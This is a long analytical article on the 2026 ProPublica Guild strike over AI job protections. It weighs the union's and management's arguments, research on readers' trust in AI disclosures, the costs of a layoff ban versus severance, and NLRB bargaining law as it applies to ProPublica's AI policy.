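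The rest of the Guild's proposal would have closed some of these gaps. Bargaining over each new use of AI would have let the union bring up vacancies and changed duties before a tool arrived. Seniority protection would have helped long-serving staff in any layoff, without the union having to prove that AI was involved.

### The union's case

The Guild expected the industry's turn to AI to make layoffs more likely, so it wanted protection before managers decided on any. If it had waited, it would have had to negotiate after managers had adopted a tool and planned their budgets around it.

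ProPublica's managers could also change. The Guild's mission statement, which The Objective quoted, describes the union as a way of preserving the newsroom's values "regardless of leadership changes or turbulence within the industry". Kirsten Berg, a reporter on the Washington picket line, told Scott that she had faith that the outlet wasn't trying to replace reporters with AI. Even staff who trusted the current managers had a reason to want the promise in a contract, because it would also bind later managers. If the current managers really had no plans to replace anyone, the promise might have barely restricted them, at least for its first few years.

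The union took care not to sound opposed to AI. *Support ProPublica Guild, ready to strike for AI safeguards* (Tucker, 2026) quoted Schleuss's letter, which praised ProPublica investigations that had used AI. For one on cuts to federal health agencies, reporters used it to sort job types into categories and then checked them all by hand. The union meant examples like this to show that the staff already knew how to use AI responsibly and so should help write the rules.

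Members also argued that the work needed people. "AI can't go and knock on someone's door," J. David McSwane, who covers civil rights, told Scott. Schleuss told Bauder that humans were better at finding stories, interviewing sources and asking hard follow-up questions than AI "ever will be".

That argument for a layoff ban is weaker than it first appears, because a sensible employer would have no reason to lay anyone off over software that could never do the job. A ban matters most if the software becomes good enough, or if managers wrongly believe it has. The ban would also have covered fundraisers and programmers, whose work does not depend on knocking on doors. The argument from accountability is stronger. However well the software writes, a newsroom needs someone who can answer for a story that turns out to be wrong.

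Timing was also part of the case. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told CJR that if contracts across the industry gave journalists no say over AI tools, that would quickly become the standard. Susan DeCarava of The NewsGuild of New York thought ProPublica's size made it a model for investigative journalism. A good clause there would have helped other unions ask for the same, and their employers could have used its absence to refuse.

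Finally, the union's supporters argued that protecting jobs would protect readers' trust. Schleuss said human involvement helps prevent errors and build trust in an outlet. Tucker, who edits The Stand and picks articles for its daily roundup, relied on ProPublica because human journalists had checked its work. Management's refusal to protect jobs gave Tucker reason to doubt that they would keep doing so. Donors would have the same reason for doubt.

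### Would a guarantee reassure readers?

Benjamin Toff, director of the Minnesota Journalism Center at the University of Minnesota, has studied how readers respond when newsrooms disclose their use of AI. *Or they could just not use it?*, by Toff and Simon, describes an experiment in which 1,483 Americans each read one of three articles that an AI company's software had produced. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Each reader saw a label disclosing the use of AI, a list of the article's sources, both or neither.

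Readers then rated the fictional news organization's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, averaging 5.9 without the AI label and 5.5 with it. The drop is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), but too large to put down to chance. The label made no clear difference to how accurate or fair people thought the article was. Although the label lowered trust in the organization, more than 80% of participants said news organizations should tell their audiences when they use AI.

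Toff found a similar pattern among the audiences of real newsrooms. Ten newsrooms in the US, Brazil and Switzerland added detailed AI disclosures to their stories and invited readers to respond, according to *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* by Trusting News, a nonprofit that trains journalists. Of the readers who responded, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. The remaining 28% said neither, according to WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026). In an earlier Trusting News survey, 94% of respondents wanted journalists to be open about using AI.

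The 42% figure probably overstates the problem, because readers chose whether to answer and those with strong views were more likely to. Toff and Trusting News also ran two controlled experiments on broader samples, with milder results. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analyzed documents lowered trust slightly but measurably. The drops for drafting and summarizing stories were not statistically significant, and translation made almost no difference. Still, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites five studies in which disclosure lowered trust, so the basic finding is not Toff's alone.

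This complicates the union's demand for disclosure. Document analysis is close to the kind of AI use that Schleuss praised at ProPublica, and telling readers about it appears to slightly reduce their trust in the newsroom. The demand is easier to defend on grounds of honesty, since readers clearly want to know.

The evidence gives more support to the demand for human involvement. In the first of the two controlled experiments, readers' confidence rose as the label explained more about how the newsroom had used AI, why, and whether a human had reviewed the result. Toff and Simon found that a list of sources largely canceled the loss of trust. A firm rule on human review gives a newsroom at least something reassuring to disclose, although Trusting News also found that learning about the AI affected people more than the explanation did.

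Neither project tested a promise about jobs, but Trusting News reported that engaged and loyal readers worry about AI causing job losses in journalism. More than 60% of its survey respondents said newsrooms should use AI only under clear ethical guidelines, and another 30% said newsrooms should never use it. All of these people might welcome a guarantee if they heard about it, but few readers see a union contract.

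One result suggests that the benefit would be limited. In the first controlled experiment, participants who saw a label stating that the newsroom had used no AI had high confidence in the organization, but so did those who saw no label. Readers may already assume that people do the work, in which case promising this would help a newsroom keep their trust but not increase it.

ProPublica may risk losing more of that trust than most newsrooms. In both projects, the drop was largest among people who generally trusted the news and among those who knew most about how journalists work. ProPublica's readers and donors probably include many people from both groups, though neither project studied donors. ProPublica therefore has good reason to be careful about how it uses AI, but a layoff ban would not have required that care. Under a ban, the company could have kept every employee and still used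 AI on every story, and some of its most loyal readers would have trusted it less even if it had disclosed each use.

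## Why did ProPublica's management refuse to guarantee jobs against AI?

ProPublica's managers said AI layoffs were unlikely and that they hoped to use the technology to do more investigative reporting, but they would not make a binding promise to protect jobs. Tyson Evans, the chief product and brand officer, and Alexis Stephens, the director of communications, made most of management's public case in the spring of 2026.

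### Management's case

Management mainly argued that nobody could predict AI well enough to make promises about it in a multi-year contract. Evans told CJR that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up", and that management didn't see the contract as "a useful vehicle to make any explicit guarantees". Stephens told Sato that the company would rather explore how AI could create "more space for investigative reporting" than make "promises we can't responsibly keep".

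AI was changing quickly. To explain news executives' reluctance, Bauder cited an essay by the investor Matt Shumer, who wrote that anyone who had not tried AI in the last few months would find it "unrecognizable". Negotiators who drafted an AI clause in December 2023, when ProPublica's talks began, would have been thinking of tools that were out of date by the time of the strike.

A contract promise is also hard to undo. Management could offer new protections at any time if AI turned out to threaten jobs, but it would need the union's consent to remove a ban it had already agreed to. An employer that doesn't know what it will need therefore has a reason to wait.

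Evans also told Bauder that a contract lasting several years should not "freeze editorial decisions". This argument is strongest for the mix of staff. If software could do most of a newsroom's production work by 2028, an editor might want to cut three production jobs and hire three reporters. A ban on AI layoffs would prevent that unless the production staff left or retrained. At a nonprofit, the editor could also argue that donors gave money to pay for investigations.

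Management also tried to show that staff had little to fear. ProPublica had never laid anyone off. Evans said that in the "unlikely event" of AI-related layoffs, it would give those affected larger severance packages. It had promised not to use AI to make digital replicas of employees' work. A spokesperson told Poynter that ProPublica's proposals on other issues mirrored the contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker.

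### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Union members drew the opposite conclusion from how quickly AI was changing. Jeremy Kohler, the St. Louis reporter, told The Objective that "as AI becomes a more powerful tool" ensuring that humans produced the work mattered more. If the Guild signed a contract without a ban and AI then became able to do half of a fundraiser's job, the fundraiser would have no such protection until the next contract. Most US union contracts also forbid strikes while they are in force, so the Guild would have little means of pressing for that protection sooner.

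The argument that it is "too soon to know" gives both sides a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle which of them should take the risk. Arguably the employer should take more of it, because it can spread the cost of an unneeded job across a large budget, while a laid-off employee loses a whole salary. But if AI made many jobs unnecessary at once, an employer might not be able to absorb the cost either.

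ProPublica's promise not to use digital replicas also weakens the argument from uncertainty, because management made it without knowing how good replicas would become or how useful a newsroom might find them. Managers probably found this promise easy because they had no wish to use replicas, whereas a promise about jobs might have required them to give something up.

The worry about freezing editorial decisions applies to some of the union's demands more than others. A right to refuse AI tools, or a duty to bargain over each new one, could slow a newsroom's use of AI, but a layoff ban would have let ProPublica adopt any tool it liked.

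Muldowney called Stephens's statement "garbled thinking" and asked how "text extruding machines" could create more space for investigative journalism. This criticism goes too far, since ProPublica's reporters had already saved time by having AI sort records that they then checked by hand. A better reply is that if AI does free people to investigate, a newsroom has less reason to lay them off.

Management's claim that it is too soon to know how AI will affect the work also weakens its claim that layoffs are unlikely. Alex Mahadevan, the Poynter AI specialist, told Bauder that the newsroom of the future would look completely different, "which means people will lose jobs", though he expected new ones too. Evans may only have meant that ProPublica had no plans for layoffs, which would be a much weaker reassurance.

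ProPublica's clean record is also limited evidence, because the newsroom had been growing for most of its history and had rarely had to decide whom to keep when money was short.

The union had a similar difficulty, though. It could argue that a ban would barely restrict ProPublica because management didn't expect layoffs, or that staff urgently needed a ban because layoffs were coming. The more convincing the second argument is, the more a ban would restrict management.

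### The same argument at The New York Times

Managers at The New York Times, where Evans used to work, defended their own refusals in much the same way that spring. In emailed answers for The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, Marc Lacey, one of the paper's managing editors, said the paper favored safeguards and had them, but thought it "imprudent to focus on adding restrictions into a contract" when the technology and its uses were changing so fast. Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, told CJR the company wanted "flexibility to iterate as the technology evolves".

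The Times's editorial principles already prohibited generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, but management resisted when the union proposed that the contract require human oversight, CJR reported. Management preferred to keep the rule as a policy, which it could change. Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the union's bargaining committee, said managers had promised not to publish AI-generated text but "could change their minds at any moment".

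According to Aronow, Times managers first struck out the union's entire AI proposal and offered a discussion committee instead. The newsroom already had one, which Aronow co-chaired. Like ProPublica, the Times did agree not to make digital replicas of employees without their permission.

Unlike the ProPublica Guild, the Times union wasn't asking for a new layoff ban. Aronow told The NewsGuild that this was because its contract already had strong language on automation and subcontracting (paying an outside business to do employees' work). Aronow said this language saved many jobs on the sports desk when the company treated its use of The Athletic, the sports site it owns, as subcontracting. The Times was thus able to change how it covered sports while keeping those people employed. This is a good answer to the claim that protecting jobs freezes editorial decisions, although it came from a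 union negotiator and the Times has far more other work to offer than ProPublica does.

The Seattle Times offered the reverse compromise. By September 2026, its management had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*. It had not agreed to guarantee every newsroom job, and the union said that copy editors and photographers remained unprotected. Since managers were willing to put an important editorial rule in a contract, a fear of freezing editorial decisions does not easily explain their reluctance to guarantee jobs. The cost of keeping people is a more likely reason.

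### What would a ban cost?

If AI layoffs are unlikely, a ban on them should usually cost an employer nothing. Almost all of its cost would come in the unlikely case that the employer wanted to make such layoffs, so how much management should mind the ban depends on how bad that case could be.

A hypothetical newsroom of 150 people has three years left on its contract when a new tool makes two production jobs unnecessary. Each job costs $100,000 a year ($78,000 in salary and $22,000 in benefits). The newsroom normally gives 10 weeks' pay as severance. One version of the contract promises 26 weeks for AI-related layoffs, while the other bans those layoffs.

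| Cost to the employer | Two unneeded jobs | Forty unneeded jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: keep the staff for three years | $600,000 | $12 million |
| Enhanced severance: 26 weeks' pay each | $78,000 | $1.56 million |

The ban costs nearly eight times as much as the severance. This hardly matters for two jobs if they are unlikely to become unneeded. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is $30,000 under the ban and $3,900 under enhanced severance, a difference of about $26,000 at a newsroom that spends $15 million a year on staff. But forty unneeded jobs would cost $4 million a year, more than a quarter of that spending. Managers might refuse that risk even if they thought it very unlikely, and this is probably the best defense of ProPublica's position.

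The figures for the ban are also upper limits, because some of the staff would leave voluntarily and the rest could do other work. In the two-job case, the ban would cost no more than severance if that other work were worth at least 87% of what the employer was paying for it. A newsroom with more stories than people to pursue them might well get that much value from a researcher. That would be harder with an employee who had laid out web pages for 20 years, and much harder with 40 people at once.

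The example leaves out the risk that a newsroom under a ban would have to defend unrelated job cuts before an arbitrator, even if it never laid anyone off because of AI.

### What severance would have done

Management offered severance as a counterproposal to the ban, according to Slashdot's extracts from Nieman Lab's report. Evans gave Bauder no figure for the severance.

Severance is worth more to employees who find work quickly. In the invented newsroom, 26 weeks' pay comes to $39,000. Someone who found an equally well-paid job after three months would be $19,500 ahead, while someone who searched for a year would be $39,000 short. The payment also wouldn't replace health insurance or let a reporter finish a long investigation already under way.

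Severance would not do much to discourage layoffs either. The employer saves $200,000 a year by cutting the two jobs, so it recovers the full $78,000 in less than five months. The AI supplement adds only $24,000 per person to ordinary severance, which is fairly low compensation for losing a job. A supplement of two years' pay would deter layoffs, but it would also bring back most of the cost management wanted to avoid.

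The offer still had some value. Las Vegas hotel workers in the Culinary Union negotiated extra severance for layoffs caused by technology, and many people regard their contract as a success for labor. But that contract also required employers to bargain over the decision to introduce AI, and ProPublica's managers had rejected ongoing bargaining over AI. Paying the larger amount in every layoff would also have avoided disputes over whether AI was the cause.

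### Could a looser ban have met management's worry?

A shorter commitment was one possibility. Unionized journalists at TIME ratified a three-year contract on May 11, 2026, less than two weeks after CJR published Evans's doubts about multiyear promises. The contract bars layoffs due to AI and requires 14 days' notice of new AI technology, according to The NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY represented journalists at TIME win new contract*. TIME's management was guaranteeing fewer jobs, however, because the unit there has just over 50 journalists, about a third as many as ProPublica's.

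Shortening the whole contract would have been clumsy, since the two sides had needed more than two years to negotiate one. It also might not have freed management from the ban on schedule, because employers generally have to maintain existing working conditions after a contract expires while they bargain over the next. The negotiators could instead have given the ban its own end date, such as having it lapse after two years unless both sides renewed it.

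A reopener clause, which lets either side restart talks on one subject while the rest of the contract stays in force, would have addressed the fear of freezing AI terms more directly. The Guild made a similar offer when it proposed bargaining over AI issues as they arose. Management's refusal is hard to reconcile with Evans's objection, because the offer would have kept AI open to negotiation for the life of the contract.

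Managers may have feared constant negotiation more than a fixed rule. Under the union's offer, even a small change to a transcription tool might have led to weeks of talks. A clause that allowed talks only once a year, or only when the company was considering job cuts, would have reduced that burden, but it would still have had to specify what happened if the talks failed. If the ban stayed in force, management would gain little from reopening it, and if it lapsed, management could wait for the talks to fail.

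An exception for financial distress could have suspended the ban on AI layoffs if, for example, audited accounts showed that revenue had fallen by 15% in a year. Even a strict ban normally allows layoffs unrelated to AI, but the exception would have let the company avoid arguing during a crisis about whether AI had caused the layoffs. The union would have given up considerable protection, because managers are most likely to look for savings from AI when money is short. The exception also would not have helped management if AI made 40 jobs unnecessary in a year when donations were strong.

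An end date seems the most promising of these, since it would have limited the harm from a bad forecast while protecting staff during the contract's first years. But the guarantee would have expired when AI was likely to be more capable, so the Guild might well have refused it.

### Which contracts should ProPublica have matched?

Accounts differed on how management compared its proposals with those at other newsrooms. Poynter reported a comparison on "other issues, including just cause", which left out AI. Stephens told Sato that other NewsGuild units had accepted what the company was proposing on the remaining issues. TheWrap reported that the proposals resembled those at The Atlantic, The New Yorker and The New York Times. If that comparison was meant to include AI, the Times was an unhelpful example, because its contract already protected staff from losing their jobs to automation, according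 to Aronow.

The NewsGuild complained in March that management had refused "many provisions that are standard in contracts across the industry". This is more persuasive for just cause than for AI, because only a minority of the union's contracts addressed AI. When Bauder reported the figure that month, 57 of its 283 contracts at US news organizations, or about one in five, mentioned AI at all, and not all of those banned layoffs. By July, Jon Schleuss, The NewsGuild's president, counted between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

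Schleuss told Bauder that such clauses were becoming harder to win because "the greedy side of the organization" ran too many newsrooms. Greed doesn't explain ProPublica's refusal well, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich, and Mark Olalde, a member of the Guild's bargaining committee, found its managers less combative over pay than Gannett's.

Olalde preferred to compare ProPublica with other nonprofits, and told Poynter that Grist and CalMatters had agreed to stronger protections. This weakens any argument that an organization funded by donations cannot afford them. CalMatters had agreed both that AI could not replace any employee's position and that laid-off staff would get at least 10 weeks' severance, according to The NewsGuild's *A hard-fought first contract victory at Calmatters, followed by layoffs*.

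CalMatters later laid people off, as that title indicates. An AI clause had not stopped it from cutting staff, which should have eased some of the fears at ProPublica. The layoffs also supported Olalde's view that a nonprofit newsroom needs rules for job cuts before it has to make any.

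## Did ProPublica have to bargain over its AI policy?

ProPublica published its own AI policy in March 2026, while its managers were refusing to make AI guarantees in a contract. The union said the company had to bargain over the policy first. The NLRB does not appear to have decided that question for ProPublica or any other newsroom. Employers generally may not change working conditions on their own during contract talks, but news organizations have unusual freedom to set ethics rules. The policy looked enough like an ethics code to give ProPublica a reasonable defense.

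### How ProPublica uses AI

ProPublica's reporters have mainly used AI to sort through large collections of material, checking the results themselves. In an issue of the company newsletter *Dispatches*, apparently from March 2025, Charles Ornstein described how this worked on a list, released by Senator Ted Cruz, of more than 3,400 "woke" science grants.

Reporters gave the list to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and asked why Cruz's office might have flagged each grant. They told the model not to guess and asked for a short quotation to support each explanation. One $470,000 grant paid for a study of how mint plants evolved and spread. As best the reporters could tell, Cruz's office had flagged it because the application used "diversify" about plants and "female" about a scientist on the team. Staff confirmed every detail before publishing the story.

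For a 2023 investigation with The Salt Lake Tribune, reporters used AI to find sexual misconduct cases among Utah's disciplinary reports on mental health professionals. They gave it keywords and confirmed examples, and two reporters reviewed each result. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune transcribed hundreds of hours of recordings with open-source software, which they hosted themselves for security. Ornstein, a managing editor, added that journalists still wrote the stories, newsletters and headlines.

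The Lenfest project to sort and route readers' tips differs from the other uses of AI because it involves the engagement team's everyday duties. No one is known to have lost a job because of any of these projects, but a tip-sorting system comes closest to doing work that an employee was hired to do.

### What the policy covers

The policy, which the company published as *ProPublica's Approach to AI*, has five principles:

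- Accountability: staff must review any work that involves AI and hold it to the usual editorial standards.
- Verification: staff treat AI output as unverified source material and check it independently.
- Transparency: ProPublica tells readers when AI plays "a meaningful role" in reporting a story.
- Integrity: ProPublica does not use AI to make or alter images, audio or video in ways that could mislead, and AI does not replace journalists' own reporting, analysis and judgment.
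- Privacy and security: staff handle sensitive information only in secure systems and take care to keep confidential source documents out of public AI tools.

TheWrap described the fourth principle as a promise not to generate or manipulate photos, video and audio with AI, but the published wording rules out only misleading uses. ProPublica could presumably still run a clearly labeled AI-made illustration.

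The policy contains nothing about layoffs, workloads, retraining or the right to refuse a tool. The closest it comes to addressing jobs is the line about not replacing journalists' judgment, but that line is about how ProPublica produces a story, not how many people it employs. The company could follow it and still lay off half its copy editors or fundraisers. Mark Olalde, of the union's bargaining committee, told Poynter that the lack of job protections was "a glaring hole."

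A shorter version of the principles also appears in ProPublica's *Code of Ethics*, which has more force. Employees must read the code when they are hired, whenever the company updates it and once a year, and must confirm in writing that they have read it. Breaking the code can lead to discipline, including dismissal, so a reporter could lose their job for failing to disclose a "meaningful" use of AI.

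### Two accounts of how ProPublica adopted it

ProPublica told Poynter that it had sent the principles to the union's bargaining committee before publishing them and that "they offered no meaningful edits." Olalde said the union had no chance to change the policy or bargain over it. In its release on the day of the strike, The NewsGuild accused the company of failing to bargain first "as required by labor law."

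Both accounts could be accurate. A company can ask for comments on a draft without being willing to negotiate over it. The committee, which objected to what the principles left out, may have suggested few edits because it agreed with what they said. Neither side has said publicly how long the committee had to respond, whether it asked to bargain or whether managers would have delayed publication if it had.

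According to The Objective, the union's April 6 charge concerned the "unilateral implementation of AI policy" from March 13, six days before the strike ballot closed. The docket, NLRB's *Pro Publica* (2026), lists one allegation, under the section of federal labor law that requires employers to bargain. The agency uses the same category for breaking a contract and for making changes without bargaining. ProPublica had no union contract yet, so the charge must have been about making changes without bargaining.

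Two earlier charges against ProPublica are easy to confuse with this one.

| Date filed | Filed by | Allegations | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2023 | The NewsGuild of New York | Coercive workplace rules | Withdrawn, August 2026 |
| November 13, 2025 | An individual | Unlawful discipline, denial of union representation, coercive statements, unilateral changes | Open, November 2025 |
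| April 6, 2026 | The NewsGuild of New York | Unilateral changes (the AI policy) | Open, July 9, 2026 |

The first two charges, filed in 2023 and 2025, cannot have been about the March 2026 policy because it did not exist yet. The 2023 charge alleged interference with employees' labor rights, not a failure to bargain. The 2025 charge does allege unilateral changes, according to NLRB's *Pro Publica, Inc* (2025), but the docket does not identify them. Its other allegations suggest a dispute over how managers treated a particular employee. One concerns "Weingarten" rights, which let union-represented employees have a representative present at an interview that could lead to discipline.

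The outcome of the April charge is unclear. Three weeks before members ratified their contract, the docket showed no activity beyond the filing. The union withdrew its 2023 charge soon after ratification and may well have dropped this one too. The lack of activity in the first three months does not mean the charge was weak. Under a new procedure that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes, whoever files a charge must submit initial evidence within two weeks, and the case then waits until an investigator is available.

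### The rule against changes during talks

The duty to bargain covers only mandatory subjects. Employers and unions may also discuss other lawful matters, called permissive subjects, but neither side may hold up a contract over them. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Borg-Warner* (1958), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*. Because an employer can generally act on a permissive subject without bargaining, the union's charge could succeed only if the AI policy was a mandatory subject.

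If the AI policy was a mandatory subject of bargaining, the union had a strong case. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), a company changed its sick leave and granted raises without bargaining over them while it was negotiating with a newly certified union. The Supreme Court held that this violated the duty to bargain, even if the company was otherwise negotiating in good faith. Such changes make it hard for a union to negotiate over the terms being changed.

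The rule applies even to changes that employees would welcome. In February 2026, the NLRB (2026) found that GE Appliances had broken the law by raising some employees' pay without their union's consent, although that union already had a contract.

"No meaningful edits" would have been a weak defense to such a charge. An employer generally can't impose a change unless talks over the contract as a whole are deadlocked, so a deadlock over AI alone would not be enough. Exceptions include emergencies and stalling by the union, but neither side seems to have said publicly that one applied.

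A union can also waive its right to bargain. OnLabor's *December 15, 2024* (2024) reported that the NLRB's *Endurance* decision that month restored a rule that a waiver must be "clear and unmistakable". The ProPublica Guild was asking for a contract article on AI at the time, so a failure to mark up the company's draft would hardly count as waiving its right to bargain over AI.

The company could more plausibly argue that it had changed nothing. The rule in *Katz* covers only significant changes, and Ornstein's newsletter shows that reporters were already reviewing AI's work by hand in 2025. But if ProPublica turned a common practice into a rule that could get someone fired, the union could reasonably call that a change.

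ProPublica might also have argued that it had a practice of revising its ethics code without negotiation. *Wendt*, a 2023 NLRB decision, would have weakened that argument because it limits employers' reliance on past practice during talks over a first contract, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2026).

### Newspapers' ethics rules

ProPublica's best defense came from a long dispute at The Mercury, a newspaper in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, that had imposed a code of ethics and a set of office rules without bargaining. In 1977, the NLRB ruled that the paper did not have to bargain over the ethics code but did have to bargain over nearly all the office rules. It also had to bargain over the penalties for breaking the code or the rules, because the threat of discipline affects job security. The D.C. Circuit (1980), a federal appeals court, held that the NLRB could not separate a penalty from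 the rule it enforced, so an employer had to bargain over both or neither, as Griggs explained in *Newspaper Guild v. NLRB* (1981).

The NLRB tried again in *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987). It recognized that editorial integrity is central to a newspaper's business and that a paper may sometimes protect it without bargaining. To qualify for this exemption, a rule must be narrowly tailored to that purpose, must not be overly broad or vague, and must apply only to the employees it needs to cover. Otherwise, a rule that affects working conditions remains a mandatory subject of bargaining.

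The exemption depends on how the employer writes the rule, and The Mercury's own code seems to have been too broad to qualify. The law firm Frantz Ward oversimplified the decision in *Health of patients not "core" to mission of hospital according to NLRB* (2011) when it wrote that a newspaper did not have to bargain over its ethics policy. The NLRB has also been reluctant to extend the exemption to other industries. In 2011, it ruled two to one against a Seattle hospital that required nurses who had not had a flu vaccine to wear masks or take antiviral drugs. The hospital had argued that preventing infection was just as central to its work.

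Most of ProPublica's principles seem to fit the exemption. The rules about checking AI output, telling readers about it and not publishing misleading images are addressed to the newsroom and protect the credibility of its journalism.

The union could have made good points in reply, though. The phrase "a meaningful role" is vague. If AI transcribes ten interviews for a story, a reporter might consider this clerical help, while an editor might think readers should know. The ethics code also says all employees must comply with every part of it, although it has some separate guidelines for staff outside the newsroom. The NLRB might have found that requirement too broad for a unit that includes fundraisers.

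Olalde's main criticism, that the policy doesn't mention jobs, does little to support the charge. An employer breaks the rule in *Katz* by unilaterally changing working conditions, and leaving jobs out of a policy does not obviously change them. The union was entitled to bargain over job protections in the contract talks and was already doing so.

ProPublica probably did not have to bargain over its basic rules on verification and honesty. It had a weaker case for not bargaining over the disclosure rule, particularly because employees could be dismissed for breaking it.

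Even a win would have gained the union little. The NLRB normally orders an employer in this position to bargain and, if the union wants, to withdraw the change. ProPublica could then have bargained in good faith and still refused a layoff ban. Compensation was unlikely too. In a February 2026 case where an employer had refused to bargain, the NLRB declined to make it pay employees for what they might have gained from a contract, according to Faegre Drinker. That employer was a hospital that had challenged its union's certification, but the NLRB would probably have been reluctant to award money in ProPublica's case as well.

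The union had no obvious reason to want the principles withdrawn, either, since it wanted them in the contract. The July agreement did require transparency about AI, according to NewsGuild of New York's *Front Page News*. The charge was probably more useful for putting pressure on ProPublica and as a basis for calling the walkout an unfair labor practice strike.

### If ProPublica replaced people with AI

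The exemption for ethics rules would not help an employer that wanted to replace its staff with software. Two Supreme Court decisions are more relevant.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain before doing so, because it had not changed its basic business and wanted to save on labor costs, which a union can offer to help with. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately that employers need not bargain over decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control". A concurring judge later quoted that phrase in the Pottstown case, *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board*.

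The Court reached the opposite result in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to close part of its business purely for economic reasons, because the burden on the employer outweighed the likely benefit of bargaining. But it expressly declined to say how its reasoning would apply to automation.

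Suppose ProPublica laid off three copy editors and had AI check the same stories. The union would compare this to *Fibreboard*, since ProPublica would still be publishing the same journalism while saving on salaries. Management would reply that it had bought a production tool, not hired other workers, and that it could choose its tools without bargaining. The union's argument seems better, because the union could offer alternatives to layoffs, such as shorter hours or retraining. If ProPublica instead stopped publishing its newsletters and closed the desk that produced them, the case would look more like *First National Maintenance*.

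Even when an employer can make the decision alone, it usually has to bargain over the effects, such as severance, transfers and the order of layoffs. The Supreme Court said in 1981 that this bargaining must happen "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", so the union should get a chance to negotiate before everyone has left.

Effects bargaining can offer less protection than bargaining over the decision itself. In a case the NLRB (2022) reviewed, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette laid off two employees after it cut two print days a week as part of a move to all-digital publishing. The agency's lawyers did not argue that the paper had to bargain over going digital. The judge who first heard the case found that the paper had to bargain over the layoffs, as an effect of that decision. But the judge thought the usual requirement of a deadlock over the whole contract did not apply to effects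 bargaining, and found the layoffs lawful. On that view, a newsroom could lay people off during contract talks after adopting AI, without first reaching agreement or deadlock on the rest of the contract.

The Lenfest tip-sorting project could have raised several of these issues without any layoffs. ProPublica might have been free to choose the system, but it would probably have had to bargain if the system substantially changed employees' duties or tracked how quickly they cleared tips. In September 2025, an NLRB judge found that a construction company had to bargain before installing surveillance cameras in its vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says* (2025).

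The duty to bargain was therefore a poor substitute for the layoff ban. It would have let the union propose alternatives, but the company could have gone ahead after a real deadlock.

### Has the NLRB issued guidance on AI?

The NLRB has issued little guidance on AI. In 2022, its general counsel, the official who decides which charges to prosecute, released a memo on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm, but the agency rescinded it in February 2025. None of the memos listed on the agency's *General Counsel Memos* page from then until February 2026 has AI in its title. The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, did not mention AI in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), an August memo on the precedents Carey wants to change.

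Older cases therefore still govern AI. In Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chair who now advises employers, said the agency regulates how employers use AI but not AI itself, and that an employer with a union has to bargain if its use of AI affects working conditions. In Kaplan's view, even a contract clause that lets the employer introduce AI doesn't remove the duty to bargain over the effects. This advice is notable because it comes from a management-side lawyer, but Kaplan was speaking about workplaces in general and did not discuss newspapers' ethics rules.

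The NLRB may overturn some of these older cases. Carey wants it to overturn *Endurance* and intends to challenge *Wendt*, which Carey blames for slowing down contracts by making the parties bargain over every issue. Republicans now hold a 3–1 majority on the board, according to Jackson Lewis. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that they reversed their first precedent, on discipline for workers' outbursts, in September 2026. The other decisions remain the law until the board overturns them.

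If *Wendt* is overruled, an employer in ProPublica's position could more easily defend a new policy as the kind of update it had always made. If *Endurance* is overruled, the effect would be greater for newsrooms that already have contracts, because a general management-rights clause might then allow them to introduce AI without bargaining.

Unions can also use their right to information. In May 2026, The NewsGuild of New York and the Times Tech Guild took legal action against The New York Times over three unanswered requests for details of its past, current and planned use of AI, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action*. The first request was made on March 26. A charge like this may be easier to win than the charge against ProPublica, since the union mainly has to show that the information is relevant to its work, not that the employer had to bargain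 before adopting a tool.

Some union supporters want Congress to act. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026, recommends the PRO Act, a broad bill to strengthen bargaining rights.

### Why the type of strike mattered

The April charge also affected the strikers' legal protection. Economic strikers who have been permanently replaced get priority for suitable openings once they offer unconditionally to return, but they may have to wait. Workers who strike over an unfair labor practice can get their jobs back when they make the same offer, even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. An employer that refuses can owe them back pay.

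For example, if ProPublica permanently replaced a fundraiser during a six-week economic strike, the fundraiser might wait months for another opening. If the strike were over an unfair labor practice, ProPublica would have to take the fundraiser back promptly.

The kind of strike depended on whether the company had actually broken the law and whether the violation had helped cause the walkout, not on the union's signs and press releases. The violation did not have to be the only cause, so the strikers could also demand higher pay without losing the stronger protection.

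Both sides could use the timing to support their case. ProPublica introduced the policy before the strike vote closed, and the union filed its charge two days before the walkout. But most members had pledged to strike before the policy existed, and in the headline of its release, the union blamed management's refusal to agree to a fair contract.

If the NLRB had found the policy lawful, the April 8 strikers would probably have counted as economic strikers, unless another violation had contributed to the walkout. Members had to decide whether to strike without knowing how the board would rule.

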